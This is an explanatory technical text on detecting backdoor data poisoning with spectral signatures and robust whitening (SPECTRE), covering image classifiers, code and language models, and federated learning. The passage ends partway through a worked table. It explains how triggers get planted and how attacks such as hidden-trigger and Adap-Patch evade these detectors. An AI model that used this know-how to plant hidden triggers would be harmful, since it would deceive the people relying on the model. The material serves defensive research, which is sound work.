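Apart from the grey pixel, a poisoned picture of a plane looks like any other plane, so only the pixel predicts the label "bird". To reduce its error on these pictures, the network has to respond to the pixel strongly enough to outweigh the wings and the fuselage. Training therefore gives the pixel a large effect on the internal activations. Because this effect is similar in every poisoned picture, their representations move together, away from those of real birds. The "bird" class then contains a large group and a small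 one with different means.

Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and later work supports it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) treat the trigger as one more feature of the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding it to one more training picture changes the network's output on pictures with that feature. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They put a red square on 1% of the photographs, relabelled these, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more red squares there were in a network's training data, the more strongly it assigned other pictures with the square to the attacker's class. Its output on clean pictures stayed the same.

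*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the effect in a single-neuron model. The neuron computes a linear score plus a quadratic term, (β/2)(u·x)², where x is the input and u is a direction that lines up with the trigger. Training on clean data sets β to zero. Poisoned data makes β non-zero, so the neuron learns to detect the trigger, while its accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share of the training data.

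Suppose the attacker poisons a share π of one class with a trigger of strength α. Without the curved term, the attack's success depends on π·α², the same product of share and squared distance that determines whether injected points rotate a principal component. With the curved term, it depends on π·α⁴, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of ten times. In simulated data with the means and covariances of handwritten 3s and 8s, a trigger of strength 1 in 1% of the examples succeeded 97% of the time with the curved term and 15% without it.

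This also suggests why a defender might miss the trigger in the raw inputs. When the attacker cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 and makes the trigger 3.2 times stronger, the trigger adds a tenth as much variance to the inputs, but the attack works as well as before. The model is much simpler than a real network, and Seddik and Seddik fix u at its best direction instead of training it. When they did train it, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

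### Raw pixels and learned representations

Tran and colleagues compared the two levels using 5,000 correctly labelled pictures and 500 poisoned ones. On the leading component of the raw pixels, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to tell them apart. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them, whereas two clean pictures of birds can differ in almost all of them. Networks often train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, which would move the trigger, but the raw signal was too weak even without this step.

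In the learned representations, the same test clearly separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. The choice of direction still mattered, since scores on a random direction did not separate the groups. The lengths of the representations differed somewhat between the groups but overlapped substantially. The test worked on many of the network's later layers, which respond more to whole objects than to edges. Tran and colleagues used the second-to-last block of layers because, on average, it let them remove the most poisoned pictures.

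### The algorithm

The defence is a projection test, applied to one class at a time:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the representation of every picture with that label.
3. Subtract the class's mean representation from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector of the resulting table, which is the leading component of the class.
5. Give each picture an outlier score, the square of its projection onto this vector.
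6. Remove the pictures with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned pictures that the defender thinks possible.
7. Retrain the network from scratch on the remaining pictures.

The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target class, but the algorithm removes images from every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 from all ten. At least 3,500 of these are clean images, or 7% of CIFAR-10's training set.

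### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues call two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t on the leading component of the combined data satisfies two conditions:

- fewer than a share ε of the clean points lie further than t from the combined mean
- fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points lie closer than t

Here ε is the poisoned share of a single class, and distances are measured along the component.

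Separability does not quite guarantee that the algorithm removes all the poison. With 5,000 clean pictures, 250 poisoned ones and ε = 5%, almost 250 clean pictures could lie beyond the threshold. If all of them scored higher than the poison, removing 375 pictures would leave about 125 poisoned ones behind. Removing 1.5ε instead of ε allows for some high-scoring clean pictures, but not for this many.

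The paper's main lemma gives a condition for separability. Let Δ be the distance between the means of the two groups, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups are separable if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

For ε = 5%, Δ² must be at least 120σ², so the means must be at least 10.95σ apart. For ε = 1%, the minimum distance rises to 24.5σ.

The proof first shows that the leading component roughly follows the line between the means. At the minimum distance for ε = 5%, the separation adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² = 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² along that line, so the leading component has at least this much variance. The spread within the groups contributes at most σ², so the separation contributes at least 4.7σ². The means are therefore at least √(4.7/0.0475)σ ≈ 9.95σ apart along the component, which puts the component within 25° of the line between them.

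By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the points in any distribution lie more than k standard deviations from the mean, so at most 5% of each group can lie more than √20 = 4.47 standard deviations from its own mean. The combined mean is 5% of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one, so it is 0.50σ from the clean mean and 9.45σ from the poisoned mean. At least 95% of the clean points therefore lie within 4.47σ + 0.50σ = 4.97σ of the combined mean, and at least 95% of the poisoned points lie more than 9.45σ − 4.47σ = 4.98σ from it. A threshold between 4.97σ and 4.98σ separates at least 95% of the clean points from at least 95% of the poisoned ones.

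Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary. It is barely large enough for these steps at 5%, and at 10% they would need about 7.4. But Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than most data have. If both groups were normally distributed, means about 4σ apart along the component would be enough at 5%.

The lemma describes whole distributions. A version for finite samples raises the constant to 10, so the means must be 14.1σ apart when ε is 5%. It also needs a number of pictures proportional to d·log(n)/ε, where d is the length of a representation and n is the number of pictures. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses CIFAR-10 representations of 4,096 numbers. At that length, the finite-sample version needs roughly a million pictures, times an unspecified constant, but a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The lemma therefore helps to explain why the method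 works, but does not guarantee that it will work on CIFAR-10.

### The component that the poison creates

Tran and colleagues measured how far apart the groups were in two backdoors, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures, with 500 poisoned pictures in each class.

| Measurement | Birds with poisoned planes | Cats with poisoned cars |
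|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, clean pictures only | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Largest singular value with poison | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| Second singular value with poison | 1,207 | 1,031 |
| Distance between the means | 68 | 81 |
| The same, in standard deviations of the clean leading component | 4.0 | 5.6 |

With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the lemma requires a distance of 8.1σ. The actual distances were well below that, but the scores still separated clearly, so the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

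In both classes, the second singular value after poisoning is close to the largest one before it, so the poison added a new leading component and pushed the old one down to second place. This agrees with the threshold calculated earlier for injected points. In the bird class, a tight group with this share of the pictures is sure to supply the leading component if it is at least about 56 away, and the poisoned planes were 68 away.

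In an image class, more poison adds variance to the component that the defender uses to find it, so a stronger attack is usually easier to detect. In the Abilene traffic monitor, by contrast, more chaff made the flood harder to detect because it shifted the components that defined normal traffic.

An attacker who changes pixels also has less control than one who sends chaff along a route. The chaff sender knows exactly which direction the chaff will strengthen, but training determines where poisoned pictures land in the representation. Tran and colleagues argue that an undetectable backdoor would have to prevent training from producing the signature. They considered this a barrier to attackers, though later attackers found ways around it.

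### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues trained a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. They tested 18 backdoors across eight pairs of source and target classes. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, in various positions and colours. They tested each backdoor with 250 and with 500 poisoned pictures added to the target class. The success rate is the share of test pictures bearing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

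| Result | 250 poisoned pictures | 500 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors with a success rate above 90% | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Lowest success rate before removal | 74.2% | 89.8% |
| Backdoors with every poisoned picture removed | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Most poisoned pictures left after removal | 57 | 7 |

After removal and retraining, the backdoors had almost no effect. A network trained on clean data also misclassifies some of these test pictures as the target class, up to 8% for one pair of classes. The retrained networks exceeded this error rate by at most one percentage point in 35 of the 36 runs. In the remaining run the rate was 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as the clean network's 92.67%, even though the removal step also discarded many clean pictures.

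Removal was least complete for the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74.2% with 250 poisoned pictures. The algorithm missed 57 of them, but retraining on the remaining data still cut the success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The backdoor probably failed because so few poisoned pictures were left. In a separate experiment with one-pixel triggers, Hayase and colleagues found that the attack stops working when the number of poisoned pictures falls to around 64.

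The other runs with 250 pictures follow the same pattern. For each of the 12 backdoors with success rates above 90%, the algorithm missed at most one poisoned picture. For the six weaker ones, it missed 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1. This fits the explanation above, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger should move the poisoned representations less. Tran and colleagues also tried VGG, an older network design in which 250 poisoned pictures were often too few to install the backdoor. With 500, the algorithm's worst result was 23 missed pictures, for one of the weakest backdoors.

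The method should work less well when the clean pictures in a class vary widely, because that variance could hide the poison. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets". The algorithm removed every poisoned picture in all eight runs when they labelled poisoned cars as pets, and missed at most six when they labelled poisoned pets as cars. After retraining, the attack's success rate never exceeded 0.3%. This was a mild test, since some real classes vary more than a mix of cats and dogs.

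### What the method assumes

In all these experiments, the defender knows a correct bound on the amount of poison, but in practice the defender has to guess. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned pictures removes 375 per class, so an attacker who adds 500 leaves at least 125 in the target class, about twice the number at which Hayase and colleagues' attack stopped working. Allowing for 1,000 would require removing 1,500 pictures from each class, nearly a third of the honest data, whether or not the class was poisoned.

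The method also assumes that the poison dominates one direction, because it scores pictures only on the leading component. If honest pictures vary more along another direction, the scores reflect that variation instead. In Hayase and colleagues' experiment, the check failed to remove the backdoor with 64 to 256 poisoned pictures but worked with 512 or more. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that it left several backdoors that used false labels largely in place.

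A high score does not prove that a picture is poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat", so the hat worked as a trigger although the training pictures were plausible and correctly labelled. They also found that a tennis ball could serve as a trigger for a network trained on unmodified data. They argue that no defence can tell a trigger from a rare natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. The spectral signature defence relies on the assumption that poisoned and clean pictures separate in the representation.

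Finally, the poisoned pictures must be a minority of their class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested increasing shares of poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger. The poisoned percentages are of the whole training set, but all the poison goes into one class, so its share of that class is much larger. The table gives the area under the curve of poison caught against false alarms, where 0.5 again means random guessing.

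| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Measured area | Area if poison ranked highest in its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

Tamang ranks each picture within its own class, so clean pictures in the other nine classes also receive top ranks. Even a perfect ordering of the target class would therefore give an area below 1, and the last column lists this calculated limit. The method came close to the limit at 1% and 5%, so most of the decline between them comes from ranking within classes. At 10% the method itself failed, even though the backdoor succeeded 97.2% of the time.

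Tamang doesn't explain this failure, but it probably results from the scoring formula, which squares each image's distance from the class mean along the leading component. When 5% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned group's mean is 19 times as far from the class mean as the clean group's mean. At 33%, it is only twice as far. At 50%, the class mean lies halfway between the two groups, so their distances from it are similar, and squaring removes the sign that would distinguish them.

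## Poison that the leading component does not show

The spectral-signature check finds poisoned pictures only if they stand out along the leading component of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes a backdoor whose poisoned pictures usually do not stand out along that component.

### Correctly labelled pictures with a hidden trigger

In this attack, the poisoned pictures have correct labels and no visible trigger. The attacker alters each picture slightly, so that it still looks like an ordinary picture of the target class but the network represents it more like a picture from another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. The attacker does not reveal the trigger until after training.

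The victim in these experiments fine-tunes AlexNet, an older network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, by retraining only its last layer to tell two classes apart. Over ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned network correctly classified 98.2% of ordinary test pictures. It correctly classified only 43.7% of source pictures with the trigger, compared with 98.7% for a network trained without poison.

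Saha and colleagues then ran the spectral check on the target class, which held 800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, and removed the 135 highest-scoring pictures. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed pictures was poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were. The check had some advantage in this test because the researchers applied it to the class they knew contained the poison.

Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, but the check caught none. It must therefore have given the poisoned pictures lower scores than many clean ones. The poisoned pictures lay near the middle of the class along the leading component, and the check discarded clean pictures at the two ends. Those removals raised the poisoned share of the class from 11.1% to 13.1%.

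Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the representations, which barely separate the poisoned and clean pictures of the target class. The victim's training method probably contributes, because every layer but the last is frozen and training cannot push the two groups apart as it does in a network trained from scratch. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *ASSET*, where they compared detection methods across 56 attack settings. Methods based on representations did much worse when the victim fine-tuned an existing network than when the victim trained one from scratch.

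Poison can get a low score on the leading component either because the poisoned and clean pictures hardly differ in any direction, or because they differ clearly in a direction that the check does not use. Saha and colleagues' test does not distinguish between these cases, and choosing better directions can fix only the second.

### When clean variation supplies the leading component

Suppose the clean pictures in a class have variance 16 along one direction of the representation and variance 1 along another. The attacker controls 5% of the pictures and places them all at distance 6 along the second direction. They are six standard deviations from the clean mean, so they should be easy to spot. But ε·a² is 0.05 × 36 = 1.8, far below the eigengap of 15, so the leading component does not change and the poisoned pictures score zero on it. They would have to be at distance 17.3 for the second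 direction to become the leading component.

The remedy is to whiten the data, or rescale them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If the defender whitens with the covariance of the clean pictures, the clean eigengap disappears, and even a modest group of poisoned pictures can determine the leading component. But the defender does not know which pictures are clean, and the covariance of all the pictures is affected by the poisoned ones.

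| Treatment | Variance along first direction | Variance along second direction | Poison's distance from the mean on the leading component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Whitened with the covariance of all pictures | 1 | 1 | No leading component |
| Whitened with the covariance of clean pictures | 0.95 | 2.66 | 5.7 |

In the middle row, whitening has removed the variance that would have revealed the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument formally. After ordinary whitening, all directions have the same variance, so PCA in effect picks one at random, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the poison. The paper also constructs a case in which filtering without whitening can only increase the poisoned share, as it did in most of Saha and colleagues' class pairs.

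### Whitening with a robust covariance

SPECTRE, the defence by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean covariance with robust statistics. It has three steps:

1. Project the representations of a class onto their k leading components.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean pictures robustly, and whiten all the pictures with them.
3. Score each picture by a weighted average of its squared scores along the whitened directions, and remove as many of the highest-scoring ones as the original check would.

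The first step is needed because estimating covariance takes many samples. The robust estimator that Hayase and colleagues use looks for combinations of measurements that vary more than a normal distribution allows, removes the points responsible and repeats the search. Its guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion pictures, ignoring constants, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Even 50 dimensions would require a million. The theorem also assumes that the clean data are normally distributed, so it motivates the method but does not apply to the experiments.

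The weights in the third step come from quantum entropy (QUE) scoring. If v is the variance along a whitened direction and v_max is the largest such variance, the direction gets the weight

exp(α(v − 1) / (v_max − 1))

With α = 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared length of the whitened representation divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55 and a direction with variance 1 a weight of 1. If k is 50 and only one direction stands out, that direction gets slightly more than half of the total weight.

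The compromise helps because the number of directions that poison occupies varies. With 500 pictures that shared a one-pixel trigger, scoring by the top whitened direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by length left 3, and scoring with α = 4 left none. With 62 pictures divided among three different pixels, scoring by length left 22, and the other two methods each left 5.

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the original check on CIFAR-10, poisoning the data with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks, they split the poisoned pictures into groups, each with a different trigger, and used all the triggers together at test time. The table gives the share of triggered test pictures that the network classified as deer.

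| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No defence | Original check | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Two wave patterns | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the original check seems to have made the attack stronger. All the pictures it removed were clean, but this raised the poisoned share only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs may account for most of the increase in attack strength.

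The original check did much worse here than in the tests by Tran and colleagues, where it removed nearly all the poison from many backdoors that used 250 poisoned pictures. One reason is the choice of classes. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned pictures on nine other pairs of classes, the number the original check caught ranged from 195 to 491.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned picture from attacks that used correctly labelled pictures and succeeded more than 10% of the time. But the trigger was visible in those training pictures, and Hayase and colleagues leave the hidden-trigger attack as a question for further research.

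### How many components to keep

No single k worked against all of these attacks. The projection can discard the direction that separates the poison if k is too small, but if k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean pictures have heavy tails, and the robust covariance estimate fails. The defence worked against one attack with 500 correctly labelled pictures only when k was at most about 55, and against another with 31 mislabelled pictures only when k was at least 85.

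SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values for k. For each one, it removes the suspicious pictures, computes the covariance of the rest, uses it to whiten the whole class, and averages the QUE scores. It keeps the k with the highest average. If the removal step found the poison, the covariance of the remaining pictures is close to that of the clean pictures, so the poison stands out strongly in the whitened class.

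| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen by average QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k, chosen with knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same average identified the poisoned class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE can therefore leave the other nine classes unfiltered, which avoids discarding a lot of clean data.

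The automatic choice did not work in every case. With 125 poisoned pictures and a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE caught at least 118 in each of the nine further pairs of classes, but with a three-pixel trigger it caught more than 100 in four pairs and fewer than 50 in the other five. When dogs were labelled as cats, it caught only one, and the retrained network still classified 67% of the triggered dogs as cats. Hayase and colleagues suspect that, in such pairs, the network merges poisoned and clean pictures before the layer that SPECTRE examines. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies training sets condensed into a few synthetic pictures, also reports that SPECTRE worked on some data sets and failed on others.

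### Attacks that keep the two groups together

Whitening can reveal a small difference in a low-variance direction, but only if one exists. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who only contributes training data can suppress the difference. They designed two attacks to do this, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and compared them with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10, mostly using 150 poisoned images labelled as the target class.

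| Measurement | Six earlier attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without defence | 89.0–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poison removed by the original check | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Success after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8–7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The silhouette score compares distances within groups with distances between groups, and a lower score means weaker separation. SPECTRE nearly eliminated the six earlier backdoors, but it and two other defences that look for separate groups in the representations had little effect on the two new ones.

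The amount of poison must be small for this result, but that alone is not enough. SPECTRE still caught 84% of the poison in an ordinary attack with only 50 poisoned pictures. The new attacks became noticeably easier to detect as the number of poisoned pictures approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway.

The poisoned and clean pictures still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the plane that best divides them and compared the distributions on either side. A defender without those labels would have to find that plane some other way. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who can only poison the data could remove this remaining difference.

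A larger share of poison does not always help the defender either. *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger is a subtle warping of the image, tested the original check on 5,000 clean and 1,172 backdoored samples, and the check could not separate them. The paper notes that the check was designed for a different threat model. It suggests that the difference the check detects in older backdoors comes from a few dominant neurons.

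Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, creates a difference between clean and poisoned examples instead of looking for an existing one. It trains a network to have a low error on a small set of trusted examples, then a high error on the whole training set. The two steps roughly cancel for clean examples, while the error on poisoned ones stays high. Every existing method they tested failed against one attack that adds imperceptible noise to correctly labelled pictures, but ASSET detected it. However, ASSET needs trusted examples, which neither the spectral check nor SPECTRE requires.

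### Spectral signatures in models of code

Code models are neural networks trained on programs, and much of their training data comes from public repositories that anyone can contribute to. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how the settings of the spectral check affect its performance on such models. The models had to summarise Python functions in a sentence. The attacker's examples all had the same false summary, which described the function as loading safely from disk.

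They used three kinds of trigger, none of which changes what the program does. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of unused code. A grammatical trigger is unused code generated at random from a set of rules. An adaptive trigger depends on the program around it, for instance through renamed variables. Examples containing each kind of trigger made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and without a defence the attack succeeded every time in all nine combinations.

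For each of the nine, Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the check. They varied the number of components used to score examples (from 1 to 50), the share of the data removed (10% or 15%), and the source of the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two widely used code models). Earlier work on code usually scored examples on ten components and removed 1.5 times as much data as was poisoned. The next table compares that setting with the best one Le and colleagues found.

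| Trigger and poisoned share | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical, 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical, 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 39% | 14% |

In the other four combinations, both settings reduced the attack's success to zero. The paper reports six improvements averaging 41.67 percentage points, but its results show only five, averaging 50 points. Le and colleagues also picked the best setting after seeing how well each attack survived retraining. A defender cannot do that without knowing the trigger, so the last column is an upper limit on what tuning might achieve.

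The number of components mattered most when there was little poison. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average against checks with one to three components, and 11% against checks with ten or more. This fits the covariance example, since a small share of poison adds little variance and so stays in one of the lower components. At 5% and 10%, checks with fewer components did slightly better, by 6 and 2 percentage points. Those differences are well within the margins of error, so the paper has much weaker evidence for its advice to use at most three components against heavy poisoning than for its advice to use many against light poisoning.

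Removing more data also helped. The average success rate was 78% when the check removed 10% of the examples and 67% when it removed 15%, although the margins of error again overlap. The summaries stayed about as good as before.

Some of the misses suggest that the check partly measured ordinary properties of code, such as length. With CodeBERT and a 10% share of adaptive triggers, the poisoned functions that escaped averaged 118 tokens (short pieces of text), while those that were caught averaged 91. With CodeT5, the escaped functions were shorter, averaging 41 tokens against 120. If program length accounts for much of the variance among clean functions, it will influence the scores whether or not a trigger is present.

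A defender needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned to decide whether to use many components or few. Le and colleagues suggest checking the model's test score. With 10% poison in both training and test data, the quality score for summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26, because the model reproduced the attacker's fixed sentence perfectly. A score far above published results may therefore indicate heavy poisoning, but this increase would not appear if the test data came from a clean source.

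Researchers often compare defences by recall, the share of poison that a check removes, to avoid retraining a model for every setting. Le and colleagues also recommend using the share of the remaining data that is clean instead. Suppose a check removes 15% of 10,000 examples and catches 90% of the poison. If 100 examples were poisoned, 10 are left, or 0.1% of the remaining data. If 1,000 were poisoned, 100 are left, or 1.2%. In their tests, 1% was enough for a fully successful attack. Over all settings, the clean share had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's actual success, compared with 0.31 for recall.

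In that comparison, the paper reports correlations of 0.57 and −0.05 at a 5% poisoned share, which is puzzling because the two measures should rank settings in almost the same order when the share is fixed. Both measures also require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare methods, but a defender cannot use them to tune one.

### Newer language models

Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code, with 1% of the data poisoned. Increasing the number of components from 10 to 50 reduced the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 12.5% and the grammatical attack's from 100% to 50%, but the fixed trigger succeeded every time with either setting. The share of clean data left behind was practically the same in each pair, so it does not explain the improvement. The test covered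 only one model and one poisoning rate, so it only tentatively supports using more components.

Some tests use fewer components than the range in which Le and colleagues saw a benefit. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) used one to five components to check CodeT5 for watermarks, hidden patterns that work much like backdoors but serve to prove ownership. If a watermark affects only about 1% of the examples, escaping such a check is weak evidence that it would escape one with 50 components. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) uses the check on models that write code from descriptions, alongside tools that scan the code for known weaknesses and need no trained model.

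Researchers have also applied the check to examples in a language model's prompt rather than in its training data. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) takes social media posts about health, computes their representations with a separate, smaller model and rescales each feature to variance 1 before finding the components. This is weaker than whitening because it leaves the correlations between features in place. In the earlier example of two network links, each with variance 5 and covariance 4, rescaling would still leave variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along the two diagonals. The smaller model was not trained on the poison either, so training has not strengthened its response to a trigger.

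*GradSentry* (2026) looks for poison in fine-tuning data before training starts, one example at a time. It computes the example's gradient for the model's output layer, a large table of numbers, and uses spectral entropy to measure how evenly the table's strength is spread over its components. If one of four components holds 97% of the strength and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, and if all four hold 25%, it is 1.39. The method assumes that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while a backdoored one pulls the model in several directions at once and so has a higher entropy.

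The method always uses the output layer, so it works the same way whether the user retrains the whole model or only a small added part. It also avoids the problem of clean examples determining a class's leading component, because it never pools the examples. Its robustness depends on whether attackers can write poisoned examples whose gradients are as concentrated as those of clean ones.

### What a component-level check should report

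A report that a spectral check found no poison is hard to interpret without the check's settings. Experiments by Hayase and colleagues show how much the result can vary on the same attack. The table gives the number of poisoned pictures that each of four versions of the check removed, where all four removed the same total number of pictures.

| Attack and poisoned pictures | Leading component only | Several components, no whitening | Several, ordinary whitening | Several, robust whitening |
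|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three pixels, 500 | 147 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| One wave pattern, 500 | 19 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns, 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Correct labels, 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |

A report should therefore include which and how many components the check used, and how the defender chose that number. Using several components instead of one accounted for most of the check's improvement on the last two attacks. It didn't help with the single wave pattern, where nearly all the improvement came from whitening.

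It should also say whether the scores were computed before or after whitening, and which covariance the whitening used. Ordinary whitening did better in these experiments than expected from the argument about random directions, probably because the QUE score uses every direction it is given. After ordinary whitening, the score resembles a Mahalanobis distance, which still detects some of the poison but suffers from masking. In the fourth row, ordinary whitening did worse than no whitening.

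The report should also include the source of the representations, because a frozen or separate model may never have learned the trigger, and the number of examples removed, because that determines how many poisoned examples a random choice would catch. In the first row of the table, a random choice of 375 pictures from 5,250 would include about 18 of the 250 poisoned ones. When a test with known poison catches far fewer than chance would, as in eight of Saha and colleagues' ten class pairs, the poison lies near the centre of the chosen components, and removing more examples from the extremes will mainly discard clean data.

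## Client updates in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to some of the clients and combines their updates with an aggregation rule. The simplest rule is a plain average, which a single hostile client can move any distance by sending a large enough update. The server never receives the clients' training examples, so it can check for poison only in the updates, which have one entry per model parameter. Several defences run PCA on the updates before averaging and discard those that look suspicious.

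### Clients that flip labels

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studied an attack that takes no technical skill. A hostile client relabels one class in its own data as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise follows the training procedure. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, and the server picked five of them in each of 200 rounds.

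The harm falls mainly on the relabelled class. When 40% of the clients labelled dogs as cats, the final model recognised almost none of the test dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. After an attack confined to the first 75 rounds, the model recovered by the end of training, but a hostile client in the last round left the model recognising 57.5% of dogs instead of 73.1%. If a server finds and blocks hostile clients while enough rounds remain, the model can therefore still recover.

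To find them, Tolpegin and colleagues look at a small part of each update:

1. Pick a class that an attacker may have relabelled, and take only the parameters in the network's final layer that feed that class's output.
2. Subtract the shared model's values from the client's values.
3. Pool these differences over many rounds and rescale each parameter to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Plot every update on the two leading components.

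A server that does not know which class to suspect repeats this for each of the ten classes. It examines these parameters because honest and poisoned updates differ mostly there. An honest client's pictures of dogs push the "dog" output up, while the same pictures labelled as cats push it down.

Pooling updates across rounds also helps when hostile clients are rare. Five updates per round over 190 rounds give about 950 points, and a single hostile client among 50 would supply about 19 of them. In any one round, that client would have only a one-in-ten chance of taking part, and PCA on five points could reveal little even if it did.

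The plots show two separate groups on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, when 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients are hostile. But Tolpegin and colleagues give no rule for drawing the boundary between the groups and report no detection or false alarm rates. Their honest clients also all hold the same mixture of classes, which makes honest updates resemble one another.

### The divide-and-conquer rule

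Flipping labels gives an attacker only indirect control over the update. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) considered attackers who write the update themselves, and proposed a projection test called divide-and-conquer (DnC). They reasoned that a hostile update can do serious harm only if it lies far from the honest ones in some direction. A group of such updates tends to determine the first principal component, so the server discards the updates with the largest projections onto that component, removing a fixed fraction of the total.

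A model may have millions of parameters, too many for PCA on complete updates, so the server first has to reduce their number. With random sampling, the rule takes these steps:

1. Choose a random sample of the parameters.
2. Subtract the average update, so that the sampled values are centred.
3. Find the leading component of the resulting table.
4. Square each update's projection onto this component, and drop the clients with the highest scores.
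5. Go back to the full set of clients and repeat with new samples.
6. Average the complete updates of the clients that survived every repetition.

In this invented round with six clients and four parameters, clients E and F are hostile. The server is configured for two hostile clients, so it drops two in each repetition.

| Client | Update | Score on parameters 1 and 3 | Score on parameters 2 and 4 | Outcome |
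|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 2, 2) | 0.5 | 8 | Dropped |
| B | (2, −2, 1, −2) | 0.5 | 8 | Dropped |
| C | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 4.5 | 0 | Kept |
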